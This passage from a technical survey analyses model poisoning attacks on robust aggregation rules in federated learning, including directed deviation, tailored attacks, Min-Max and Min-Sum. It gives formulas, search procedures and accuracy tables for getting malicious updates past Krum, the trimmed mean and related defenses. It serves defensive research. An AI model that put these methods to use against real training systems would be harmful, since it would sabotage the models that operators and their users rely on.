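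In their experiments with the defense based on the trimmed mean, accuracy on MNIST fell 84.2 points, from 96.1 to 11.9 percent, which is close to random guessing. Their most damaging attack on the trimmed mean alone lowered accuracy by only 11.6 points. Accuracy also fell to near chance on CIFAR-10, Purchase and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each writer is a client.

The last step of the argument works only if the server takes a plain average of the remaining clients, whereas the original defense applies the robust rule to them again. If the server removes 20 of 100 clients and all of those are honest, the remaining 80 include 20 malicious ones, and a trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end still discards every huge value. The attacker's share would rise from 20 to 25 percent, which by the earlier calculation for normal values would increase the largest possible shift from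 0.42 to about 0.55 standard deviations. The defense would therefore be harmful in such a round, but it would not reduce the model's accuracy to chance. The measured collapse is what one would expect from plain averaging, so it is probably weak evidence about the defense as first proposed.

The same experiments also partly support the defense. When the attacker had full knowledge, the impact of directed deviation on CIFAR-10 fell from 15.8 points with the trimmed mean alone to 8.9 with the defense for one network, and from 25.2 to 14.8 for another. On FEMNIST, the impact rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.6.

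*FedVal* (2023) considers loss-based rejection a strong defense but notes that the server must know the number of malicious clients and that validating every update takes a lot of computation. With 100 clients, the server must run its rule and evaluate a model about 100 extra times per round. Researchers still use these defenses as baselines, though not always in their original form. *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes Union as rejecting an update only if both its error rate and its loss are abnormal, whereas the original rejects an update if either the error-rate method or the loss method would. The changed version removes fewer clients, so its results don't show how well the original would have done.

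## Attacks tailored to a known rule: choosing a direction and searching for the largest accepted shift

Directed deviation needs a separate derivation for every rule, exact for the trimmed mean and approximate for Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced these derivations with one procedure, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021. The attacker estimates the average honest update, chooses a direction to shift it, and searches for the shift size that does the most harm under the server's rule. This lowered accuracy more than directed deviation did against every rule they tested. That result is surprising for the trimmed mean, because directed deviation already moves each parameter as far as any attacker can in a single round.

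### One formula for the malicious update

All malicious clients send the same vector,

$$g' = \bar g + \gamma\,p ,$$

where $\bar g$ is the reference update, $p$ the perturbation direction and $\gamma$ the scaling factor. With full knowledge, the attacker averages the honest updates of all $n$ clients, including those its own clients would have sent. With partial knowledge, it averages only the $m$ updates that its own clients compute from their data. The goal is to move the server's result as far as possible from $\bar g$:

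$$\max_{\gamma,\,p}\; \lVert \bar g - A(\underbrace{g',\dots,g'}_{m},\, g_{m+1},\dots,g_n)\rVert .$$

Gradient descent, the usual tool for such a problem, needs the derivative of the aggregation rule $A$, but robust rules are generally not differentiable. While Krum selects an honest update, for example, small changes to $g'$ have no effect on the output until it jumps to a different client's vector, so the attacker cannot tell which small change would help. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix $p$ in advance and search only for $\gamma$, which reduces the number of unknowns from the number of model parameters to one.

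Fixing $p$ also compensates for the objective, which measures distance but ignores direction. If the attacker could choose $p$ freely against the trimmed mean, the best solution would push each parameter in whichever direction allows the larger shift. Fang and colleagues tried this undirected attack on MNIST, and the error rate was slightly lower than with no attack. The choice of direction therefore matters at least as much as the search for the largest shift.

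### Three candidate directions

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr test three directions, each closely related to an earlier attack.

| Direction | Formula for $p$ | Effect on the malicious update | Related attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse unit vector | $-\bar g / \lVert \bar g \rVert$ | shortens the average honest update, then reverses it | inner product manipulation |
| Inverse standard deviation | $-(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d)$ | shifts each parameter in proportion to the spread of honest values | A Little Is Enough, with the opposite sign |
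| Inverse sign | $-\operatorname{sign}(\bar g)$ | shifts every parameter by the same amount against its gradient | directed deviation for Krum |

The same $\gamma$ moves the update by different distances in different rows. In a model with a million parameters, $\gamma = 1$ moves it by a distance of 1 along the inverse unit vector and 1,000 along the inverse sign vector.

The most damaging direction depends on the dataset and the aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10, the inverse standard deviation did the most damage under every rule except Krum, where the inverse unit vector was better. Under Multi-Krum with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the impacts were 36.8 points for the inverse standard deviation, 16.3 for the inverse sign and 14.2 for the inverse unit vector. The inverse unit vector was best against every rule on the Purchase shopping records, and the inverse sign was best on MNIST.

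The attacker has to choose a direction before it can see how training ends, so it runs a small simulation on its own clients' data. On MNIST, where 20 of 100 clients were malicious, it simulated a system of 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, attacked it once with each direction, and kept the direction with the largest impact. The directions ranked the same in the simulations as in the real training runs. This is unsurprising on iid data, because the attacker's data resemble everyone else's, but the ranking was also the same on FEMNIST, which is non-iid.

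### When the wrong direction helps the server

On MNIST with Krum, the attack using the inverse unit vector raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the one using the inverse sign lowered it by 24.1 points. On Purchase, the inverse unit vector reduced Krum's model to random guessing.

The formula may explain how an attack can help training. With the inverse unit vector, the malicious update is $(1 - \gamma/\lVert\bar g\rVert)\,\bar g$. If $\bar g$ has length 2 and Krum accepts only shifts up to 1.5, the attacker sends a quarter of the average honest update, which still points in the right direction. It is also less noisy than any single honest update, because averaging cancels much of the noise. Without the attack, Krum would have returned one client's noisy update, so the server receives a better update with the attack.

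A Little Is Enough had a similar effect on Purchase, where with full knowledge it raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1 to 77.9 percent. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say the small added noise acted as regularization, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. It is at least as plausible that the malicious vector helped because it was close to the average of the updates. Without an attack, Multi-Krum reached 91.9 percent on the same data, so Krum was losing almost 30 points by using a single update, and a vector near the average would recover some of that loss.

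### Searching for the scaling factor

For Krum, the attacker can test any $\gamma$ by running the rule on its own copy of the updates and checking whether the output is malicious. If Krum accepts every shift up to some limit and rejects every larger one, the attacker can find the limit by bisection. It starts with a large $\gamma$, lowers it after a rejection, raises it after an acceptance, and halves the step each time. The search ends when $\gamma$ is within a small tolerance of the last accepted value.

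The algorithm printed in the paper does not quite do this. It sets a variable called *step* to half the starting value $\gamma_0$, then repeatedly moves by half of *step* and halves *step*. The moves are $\gamma_0/4$, $\gamma_0/8$, $\gamma_0/16$ and so on, for a total of $\gamma_0/2$. If the server accepts only values below $\gamma_0/2$, the search approaches $\gamma_0/2$ from above and never finds an accepted value. Setting *step* to $\gamma_0$ at the start corrects this, because the moves then add up to $\gamma_0$ and the search can reach any value between 0 and $2\gamma_0$.

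Suppose the search starts at 10 and the rule accepts shifts up to 3.

| Test | As printed | Corrected bisection | Halving, as in directed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, no | 10, no | 10, no |
| 2 | 7.5, no | 5, no | 5, no |
| 3 | 6.25, no | 2.5, yes | 2.5, yes (stops) |
| 4 | 5.63, no | 3.75, no | |
| 5 | 5.31, no | 3.13, no | |
| 6 | 5.16, no | 2.81, yes | |
| 7 | 5.08, no | 2.97, yes | |

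About 14 tests are enough to locate the limit to within 0.001. An attacker could also avoid the printed error by choosing a starting value less than twice the limit, but would not know the limit beforehand. Given the strong results, the experiments probably used either a suitable starting value or a corrected search.

The finer search increases the attack's impact. On MNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on Krum uses the same starting point and direction as their version of directed deviation and differs only in how it searches for $\gamma$. When the attacker had full knowledge, the impact was 33.9 points, compared with 20.5 for directed deviation.

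### What the attacker maximizes under each rule

Each rule needs its own version of the objective.

| Rule | What the attacker looks for |
|---|---|
| Krum | the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum outputs the malicious update |
| Multi-Krum | the largest $\gamma$ at which the server selects all $m$ malicious updates |
| Bulyan | the same, for the updates selected in its first stage |
| Adaptive federated averaging | the same, for the updates that remain after filtering |
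| Trimmed mean, median | the $\gamma$ that moves the result furthest from $\bar g$ |

**Multi-Krum and Bulyan.** If the server selects every malicious update, fewer places remain for honest ones. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, the repeated version of Multi-Krum averages at most 27 updates, so the attacker supplies at least 37 percent of the result instead of 20 percent. Needing every malicious update to be selected also limits $\gamma$. The malicious updates are identical, so each time the server selects one and sets it aside, the others lose a neighbour at distance zero, and the last one has only honest neighbours. By the distance estimate used earlier for A Little Is Enough, the shift can then be about as long as the noise in an honest update, while plain Krum would accept 1.27 times that length.

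The attack on Bulyan has no separate condition for the second stage, which filters each parameter. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that this filter cannot remove the malicious values because their distribution is too similar to that of honest ones.

**Adaptive federated averaging.** *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) proposed this rule, which compares updates by direction and keeps a record of each client's behaviour. In each round, the server does the following:

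1. It averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data and a better record.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each update and this average. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
3. It compares the mean of the similarities with their median. If the mean is lower, it removes updates whose similarity is more than $\xi$ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it removes those more than $\xi$ standard deviations above it.
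4. It recomputes the average without the removed updates, raises the threshold $\xi$ a little to protect honest clients, and repeats until it finds nothing more to remove.

Removing the updates most similar to the average can help because malicious updates with very large norms can, as a group, pull the average towards themselves and then match it better than honest updates do.

The server also estimates the probability that each client sends good updates, which starts at 0.5 and is adjusted after every round. It blocks a client permanently once there is a 95 percent chance that this probability is below 0.5. If the server starts as though it had already received two good and two bad updates from a client, five rejected updates in a row are enough to block that client. The server compares each update with one average instead of with every other update, so the computation grows in proportion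 to the number of clients, while Krum's grows with the square of that number.

A large group of attackers can evade this filter by increasing the standard deviation it measures. If all honest updates have nearly the same similarity and the malicious ones share a different value, the malicious value is 2.5 standard deviations from the median when 20 percent of clients are malicious, but 2.2 when 30 percent are. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulate the filter to find the largest $\gamma$ that passes. They assume that all clients have equal weights and expect that knowing the real weights would make the attack stronger.

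Trimmed mean and median have no acceptance test for the attacker to pass. As $\gamma$ grows, the aggregate moves further in the chosen direction until every malicious value lies beyond all the honest ones, and then it stops changing. Any sufficiently large $\gamma$ therefore produces the largest shift, so the attacker doesn't need to search for one.

The condition for Multi-Krum also works for other rules that select updates and average them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use it to attack their own defense, Divide-and-Conquer, a spectral filter of the kind discussed below.

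### How much more damage the tailored attacks did

In the main experiments, 20 percent of the clients were malicious. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50 clients with 1,000 images each, the Purchase experiments used 80 clients, and the MNIST experiments used 100. For FEMNIST, the server sampled 60 of 3,400 clients in each round. Each result is the average of three runs. The table shows attack impact in percentage points when the attacker has full knowledge, first for directed deviation and then for the tailored attack. VGG11 is a second image-recognition network.

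| Rule | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 21.8 / 43.6 | 21.1 / 49.1 | 6.0 / 61.3 | 20.5 / 33.9 | 18.3 / 30.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.6 / 36.8 | 8.5 / 32.5 | 13.7 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 18.6 | 34.5 / 78.8 |
| Bulyan | 12.3 / 45.6 | 25.9 / 53.0 | 14.7 / 28.7 | 6.9 / 7.5 | 38.9 / 41.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.8 / 45.8 | 25.2 / 37.2 | 1.8 / 23.4 | 1.8 / 11.0 | 7.2 / 24.3 |
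| Median | 12.9 / 40.9 | 24.7 / 34.5 | 0.2 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 4.4 | 2.7 / 30.2 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 7.0 / 47.0 | 10.2 / 42.3 | 1.5 / 3.4 | 0.7 / 2.5 | 6.2 / 77.0 |

The tailored attack is the most effective in all 30 cases. With AlexNet, it reduces accuracy to 9.9 percent under Krum, which is chance level for ten classes, and to 21.9 percent under the trimmed mean. It does much less damage on MNIST, where five of the six rules lose less than 20 points. Adaptive federated averaging is the most robust rule on MNIST and Purchase but one of the weakest on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, so a rule's robustness on one dataset is weak evidence of its robustness on another.

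According to the paper's abstract, the new attacks reduce accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. Such ratios can be misleading. The ratio is 55 for the median on Purchase because directed deviation reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points there, and it is below 1.1 for Bulyan on MNIST and FEMNIST. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute an unexpected 3.9-point difference elsewhere in their results to chance, so the 0.6-point gap for Bulyan on MNIST is not reliable evidence of a better attack.

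Partial knowledge was almost as effective as full knowledge against most rules. The impact on the trimmed mean with AlexNet fell only from 45.8 to 45.0 points. Krum was the main exception, where the impact fell from 49.1 to 32.2 points with VGG11 and from 30.0 to 2.9 on FEMNIST. The researchers explain that Krum outputs a single update, so an attacker who sees every honest update can set $\gamma$ exactly at the limit. An attacker who has to estimate the spread of the honest updates may guess too low and make a smaller shift than Krum would accept, or guess too high and have the malicious update rejected.

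The tailored attack reduced models trained with Krum to random guessing on both CIFAR-10 and Purchase when the attacker had partial knowledge and controlled only 5 percent of the clients.

The attacks were weaker when only some clients took part in each round. When the server used 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the full-knowledge impact with AlexNet fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points for the trimmed mean and from 43.6 to 34.0 for Krum. With ten malicious clients in the pool, about 8 percent of these samples contain no malicious clients and another 27 percent contain only one. The test puts Bulyan at a disadvantage because it needs at least 11 clients, one more than the server used, to tolerate two malicious ones. Real cross-device systems also have far more than 50 clients.

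### Why the best attack on one round can do less damage

Directed deviation is optimal against the trimmed mean in any single round, but on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet it reduced accuracy by only 15.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the tailored attack.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give two reasons for the gap between their attack and directed deviation. First, their attack pushes the result as far as possible from the honest average, whereas they call directed deviation a heuristic. Second, they choose the most harmful direction for each task. The first reason cannot explain the gap, because directed deviation already pushes every parameter to its limit on the side it picks. With the inverse sign or the inverse unit vector and a large $\gamma$, their attack pushes the trimmed mean to the same limits on the same sides.

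The choice of direction could explain this on CIFAR-10. The inverse standard deviation, which worked best there, shifts every gradient value downwards in every round, so its effects on the model add up, whereas directed deviation changes direction with the gradient, so its effects can cancel out. This explanation is an inference, but the results for A Little Is Enough support it. That attack also pushes in the same direction every round. For symmetric noise, it cannot move any parameter further in one round than directed deviation does, yet it lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet by 22.8 points, seven more than directed deviation did.

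*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), which introduced PoisonedFL, reports how many parameters the directed deviation attack pushed in the opposite direction from the previous round on MNIST. The server used the trimmed mean, and the attacker saw the honest updates. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10 percent of the pushes reversed and the model's error rate was high. Over roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40 percent reversed, close to the 50 percent expected from random signs, and the model became accurate again.

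Cancellation does not explain the whole difference between the two attacks. On MNIST and Purchase, the best directions were the inverse sign and the inverse unit vector, which also follow the current gradient and should reverse as often as directed deviation does. Yet against the trimmed mean, the tailored attack reduced accuracy by 11.0 points on MNIST and 23.4 on Purchase, while directed deviation reduced it by 1.8 on each. A smaller $\gamma$ would not help the attacker either, since it can only reduce the push on each parameter. The remaining gap may come from how the researchers implemented directed deviation, or from effects over many rounds that the one-round analysis misses. Running both attacks in the same code, with the inverse sign and a very large $\gamma$, would help distinguish these explanations, because the server should then compute nearly the same result under either attack.

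### Training the malicious update inside the accepted region

Later attacks use training to find the harmful update instead of fixing its direction in advance. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control (2023)* fine-tunes a reference model until its accuracy is low, while keeping the changes small enough to pass robust rules. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds the conditions of a particular rule into this kind of training.

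They study systems that use local differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its update before sending it so that the server can learn little about any one training example. The attacker intercepts the noisy honest updates, so it knows everything the server receives but not the clients' data. It then builds a malicious model in four steps.

1. It starts from a central point. For Multi-Krum this is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the honest models. For the trimmed mean it is their average.
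2. It takes a training step that increases the loss on its own data.
3. It moves the result back into a region that the rule is likely to accept. For Multi-Krum, the malicious model may be no further from the geometric median than the nearest honest model is. For the trimmed mean, each value must lie within the range that remains after dropping the $\beta$ lowest and $\beta$ highest honest values.
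4. It repeats the second and third steps, and all malicious clients can send the final model.

The loss now determines the direction, and the rule determines how far the attacker can go. The condition for Multi-Krum makes sense because a point closer to the center than every honest model usually has a low score. The condition for the trimmed mean is stricter than it needs to be because malicious values can do harm even when the server trims them, as directed deviation shows. For example, if 3 of 20 clients are malicious and the server drops five values at each end, malicious values inside the permitted range shift the result less than values below all the honest ones would.

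Wang and colleagues tested the attack with 20 clients and nearly iid data. In the two systems that add noise to gradients during training, three malicious clients raised the error rate above 60 percent under Multi-Krum. Reversed training without the rule's conditions was far weaker. In one of these systems, on Fashion-MNIST with three malicious clients, it raised Multi-Krum's error rate only from 22.4 to 30.6 percent. Under the trimmed mean, three malicious clients using the full attack raised error rates to as much as 90 percent on MNIST and more than 50 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

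A third system, which reduces each parameter to one of two possible values, was harder to attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attacker had to control four or five of the 20 clients to have a significant effect under Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, one or two were enough, depending on the network.

Stronger privacy made the systems easier to attack. At the strongest privacy setting tested for the two systems with noisy gradients, one or two malicious clients could mount a highly effective attack, even under robust rules. This fits the analysis in A Little Is Enough, because privacy noise spreads the honest updates further apart, so a malicious update can deviate more without standing out. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with random updates and simpler forms of reversed training, so their results do not show whether it does more damage than a fixed direction with a well-chosen $\gamma$.

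## Min-Max and Min-Sum: attacks that do not need to know the rule

If a server operator keeps its aggregation rule secret, an attacker has to guess the rule to tailor an attack to it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for this situation in their 2021 paper. They reasoned that most robust rules discard or weaken updates that lie far from the rest. The attacker therefore measures how far apart the honest updates are and shifts the malicious update as far as that spread allows. The malicious update is still $g' = \bar g + \gamma p$, but the attacker tests each $\gamma$ against the honest updates instead of against the server's rule.

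### The two constraints

Min-Max uses the largest $\gamma$ for which

$$\max_i \lVert g' - g_i\rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert .$$

The malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances:

$$\sum_i \lVert g' - g_i\rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2 .$$

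Min-Sum limits the malicious update's total squared distance from the honest updates to the largest total squared distance between any honest update and the others. In both Min-Max and Min-Sum, all malicious clients send the same vector.

An attacker who doesn't know the rule cannot choose the best direction $p$ for it either. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr choose the direction that does the most damage under the largest number of rules. For example, they use the inverse standard deviation for CIFAR-10 and the inverse unit vector for Purchase. The chosen direction can be a poor one for a particular rule, as it is for Krum on CIFAR-10.

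### How far the attacker can go

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find $\gamma$ by the same search as in their tailored attacks, but a short calculation gives it directly. Suppose the attacker knows $k$ honest updates and uses their mean $\bar g$ as the reference update. For any vector $x$,

$$\sum_i \lVert x - g_i\rVert^2 = k\,\lVert x - \bar g\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so it cancels when this formula replaces both sides of the Min-Sum constraint. What remains is

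$$\lVert g' - \bar g\rVert \le \max_i \lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert .$$

Min-Sum therefore lets the attacker place the malicious update as far from the mean as the farthest honest update, in any direction.

Min-Max also has a direct solution, but it depends on the direction. Let $p$ have length 1, let $D$ be the largest distance between two honest updates, and let $r_i$ be the distance of update $i$ from the mean. Let $c_i = \langle p, g_i - \bar g\rangle$ measure how far update $i$ already lies in the attacker's direction. Each honest update then limits the shift, and the strictest limit applies:

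$$\gamma = \min_i \left( c_i + \sqrt{c_i^2 + D^2 - r_i^2} \right).$$

For example, four honest clients send (2, 2), (2, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 0). Their mean is (2, 0), and the attacker pushes in the direction (−1, 0).

- **Min-Sum:** The farthest honest updates, (2, 2) and (2, −2), are 2 away from the mean. The attacker can shift the mean by 2 and sends (0, 0). Its squared distances to the honest updates add up to 26, the same as for (2, 2).
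- **Min-Max:** The largest distance between two honest updates is 4. The update (3, 0) sets the strictest limit, because it lies on the side the attacker is moving away from. The attacker can shift the mean by 3 and sends (−1, 0), which is exactly 4 away from (3, 0).

Neither malicious update is certain to evade a robust rule. If one malicious client joins these four, Krum outputs the honest update (1, 0) under both attacks. The example also contradicts Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's statement that staying inside the honest group keeps the norms of malicious and honest updates similar. The Min-Sum update has norm 0, while the smallest norm among the honest updates is 1.

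### Which constraint is stricter

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call Min-Sum the stricter constraint and say that Min-Max searches a much larger region. This is true in the example above but not in general. Suppose three honest clients send 1, 1 and 4, and the attacker pushes down from their mean of 2. Min-Sum allows a shift of 2, so the attacker can send 0. Under Min-Max, the malicious value must stay within 3 of the honest 4, so the attacker can send nothing lower than 1.

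The gap can be much larger. If 99 clients send 0 and one sends 100, the mean is 1, and an attacker pushing downwards can reach −98 under Min-Sum but only 0 under Min-Max. Min-Max can also allow a longer shift than Min-Sum, but always less than twice as long.

For large models with iid data, Min-Max and Min-Sum can allow nearly the same shift. If the honest updates differ by independent noise of equal strength, both limits are about $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, and with 50 known updates they differ by only about 2 percent. Min-Max allows a clearly larger shift when noisy updates lie on opposite sides of the mean, because this increases the largest distance between two updates. The clearly larger shift comes from Min-Sum when a single update is much noisier than the rest.

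### Full-knowledge results

The main comparison is with A Little Is Enough, which also requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule. The table gives attack impact in percentage points, in the order A Little Is Enough / Min-Max / Min-Sum. The figures come from the same experiments as the full-knowledge results for the tailored attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST | FEMNIST |
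|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 9.9 / 17.4 / 30.1 | 24.1 / 9.7 / 28.7 | −15.8 / 60.6 / 59.1 | 12.4 / 0.1 / 28.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 / 9.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.5 / 27.8 / 30.8 | 23.6 / 32.0 / 26.5 | 1.5 / 20.4 / 18.4 | 6.1 / 16.3 / 13.2 | 15.7 / 79.5 / 61.7 |
| Bulyan | 33.8 / 35.5 / 44.5 | 36.4 / 34.2 / 46.7 | 10.9 / 23.4 / 30.0 | 9.2 / 4.8 / 8.2 | 32.0 / 20.1 / 40.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 22.8 / 41.6 / 33.5 | 28.4 / 34.5 / 23.6 | 2.3 / 16.9 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 11.6 / 9.3 | 19.1 / 29.7 / 26.8 |
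| Median | 20.7 / 34.7 / 39.6 | 28.9 / 34.4 / 30.3 | 0.5 / 11.6 / 11.3 | 1.9 / 3.6 / 2.2 | 12.0 / 26.7 / 17.1 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 5.9 / 31.5 / 16.9 | 10.6 / 21.9 / 10.4 | 0.7 / 1.4 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 2.2 | 7.4 / 74.4 / 50.0 |

Among the attacks that do not use the server's rule, Min-Max does the most damage in 18 of the 30 cases, Min-Sum in 11 and A Little Is Enough in one. The better of the two new attacks also beats directed deviation in 28 cases, although directed deviation uses the rule. The tailored attack beats both new attacks in 24 cases. In the other six, it falls short of the better one by at most 1.3 points, except against the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, where Min-Max lowers accuracy by 29.7 points and the tailored attack by 24.3. Knowing the rule helps most against adaptive federated averaging on CIFAR-10 and against Krum.

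The comparison is less favourable to the new attacks than it looks, because the version of A Little Is Enough in these tests was probably weak. On CIFAR-10, Min-Sum shifts each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation, as A Little Is Enough does but with the opposite sign. If $r_i$ is again the distance of honest update $i$ from the mean, Min-Sum's shift, measured in standard deviations, is

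$$\gamma = \frac{\max_i r_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1k\sum_i r_i^2}} \;\ge\; 1 .$$

Min-Sum therefore shifts every parameter by at least one standard deviation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr calculated the shift for A Little Is Enough from the number of clients, which gives less than half a standard deviation with 10 attackers among 50. Baruch and colleagues had used a full standard deviation on CIFAR-10. Part of Min-Sum's advantage may come from a larger shift that A Little Is Enough could also have used. Min-Sum still has the practical benefit of calculating a suitable shift from the updates, without trial and error.

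Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried Min-Max on the trimmed-mean version of the defense by Fang and colleagues, which rejects clients by error rate and loss. In all five setups, the attack had a larger impact on this defense than on the trimmed mean alone. The impact rose from 11.6 to 23.4 points on MNIST and from 29.7 to 81.6 on FEMNIST. Min-Max does not send enormous updates, so these results are better evidence against the defense than those from the attack with arbitrarily large updates. However, they have the same weakness if the server took a plain average of the remaining clients' updates.

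### Why Krum and averaging rules respond differently

Min-Sum does more damage than Min-Max in nine of the ten tests with Krum or Bulyan, while Min-Max does more in 17 of the 20 with other rules. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say this is because Min-Max usually shifts its updates further from the honest group, where Krum is more likely to reject them.

If Krum rejects the malicious updates, the attack has no effect in that round. By the earlier estimate, with 20 attackers among 100 clients, Krum rejects shifts longer than about 1.28 times the noise in a typical honest update. Min-Sum's shift is as long as the noise in the farthest honest update, so it stays below this limit unless that update is unusually noisy. A slightly larger shift can exceed the limit in every round. This would explain why, on MNIST, Min-Sum lowered Krum's accuracy by 28.5 points and Min-Max by only 0.1. On Purchase, however,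 Krum fell to almost random guessing under both attacks, so Min-Max's shift does not always exceed the limit.

Bulyan filters updates in two stages, and one that is too far out can fail at either.

Multi-Krum averages many updates, so an attack can still work when the server rejects some of the malicious ones. Suppose the server averages 30 updates, including all ten malicious ones, each shifted by 1. The result moves by 10/30, or 0.33. If each malicious update is shifted by 2 and the server accepts only six, the result moves by 12/30, or 0.4. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, Min-Max has a greater effect on Multi-Krum because each of its updates does more harm, even though the server selects fewer of them.

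The trimmed mean and the median have no acceptance test, so a larger shift helps the attacker even if the server trims most of the malicious values.

### Where A Little Is Enough does better

A Little Is Enough beats Min-Max in six of the 30 cases, all of them with Krum or Bulyan. With VGG11 and Krum, for example, it lowers accuracy by 24.1 points, while Min-Max lowers it by 9.7. It beats Min-Sum in three cases, two of them by a point or less. In the third, the trimmed mean with VGG11, it lowers accuracy by 28.4 points and Min-Sum lowers it by 23.6. The size of the shift cannot explain this result if A Little Is Enough really used a shift below half a standard deviation. The two attacks move the parameters in exactly opposite directions, and one direction may have been more harmful for this network. Chance may also have contributed, since each figure is an average of only three runs.

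The new attacks lose some of their advantage when only a subset of clients takes part in each round. In CIFAR-10 tests where the server used 10 of 50 clients per round, A Little Is Enough and Min-Sum had almost equal impact against Krum with AlexNet, at 19.9 and 19.7 points. With VGG11, A Little Is Enough was slightly ahead of both new attacks under Multi-Krum and adaptive federated averaging. Under the trimmed mean with AlexNet, Min-Max's impact fell from 41.6 to 9.4 points. Against the median, the new attacks remained much stronger, with 20.3 points for Min-Max and 4.1 for A Little Is Enough.

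### Unusual clients widen the limits

Both constraints depend on the honest updates farthest from the others, so a few clients with unusual data can let the attacker send a much more extreme update. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Their mean is 1.125, and an attacker using Min-Sum to push the aggregate down can send a value as low as 0.9. If a fifth honest client sends 5.5, the mean rises to 2 and the attacker can send a value as low as −1.5.

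This one client does not help a Min-Max attacker, because the malicious value may be at most 4.6 away from 5.5 and so still cannot go below 0.9. If another honest client sends −1.5, the largest distance between two honest values grows to 7, and the attacker can send −1.5 under Min-Max too. Real non-iid data often produce unusual updates in many directions, which loosens both constraints.

Krum, however, compares each update only with its nearest neighbours. If one malicious client sends −1.5 alongside the first five honest values, its Krum score is 19.81, while the honest value 1.1 has a score of 0.09, so Krum outputs 1.1. The unusual client greatly widened the attacker's limit but hardly affected the scores of the four clients that agree.

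This fits the results on the non-iid FEMNIST data. Under Min-Max, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 7.1 percent, while Krum's fell by 0.1 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that when the data vary this much, the malicious updates can be so far from the honest ones that Krum easily discards them.

Under Min-Max on FEMNIST, Krum had the highest accuracy of the six rules, at 69.2 percent. Without an attack, it reached 69.3 percent, while the trimmed mean reached 86.7. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "robustness tax" for the accuracy that rules like Krum lose even without an attack. Krum is also not generally safer on non-iid data, which violate the assumption behind its guarantees, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out.

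### Later tests and altered constraints

Min-Max and Min-Sum are still standard tests for new defenses, for example in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), and *XFED* counts them among the state-of-the-art attacks. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) used them to test a defense with 25 percent malicious clients. The table shows the attack impact it reports for four older rules, in percentage points, again in the order A Little Is Enough / Min-Max / Min-Sum. Shakespeare is a text dataset. A Little Is Enough used a shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

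| Rule | MNIST (iid) | FEMNIST (non-iid) | Shakespeare (non-iid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.0 / 3.7 / 3.6 | 3.2 / 25.5 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 4.6 / 0.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.5 / 7.8 / 7.7 | 6.4 / 52.4 / 5.5 | 1.3 / 5.6 / 0.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.2 / 29.7 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 57.0 / 5.6 | 3.9 / 8.0 / 0.2 |
| Bulyan | 4.0 / 31.1 / 27.0 | 18.1 / 57.9 / 16.6 | 1.8 / 6.3 / 0.2 |

On MNIST, Min-Sum has almost the same impact as Min-Max on both the plain mean and the trimmed mean, as expected if the two constraints nearly coincide on iid data. The gap is large on the other datasets because Xu and colleagues used a "stealthy" version of Min-Sum there, which replaces the maximum on the right-hand side of the constraint with the minimum. With squared distances, the malicious update could then be no further from the mean than the *nearest* honest update. We can therefore infer little from the stealthy version's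 low impact on FEMNIST about the original Min-Sum, which lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 26.8 points in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests.

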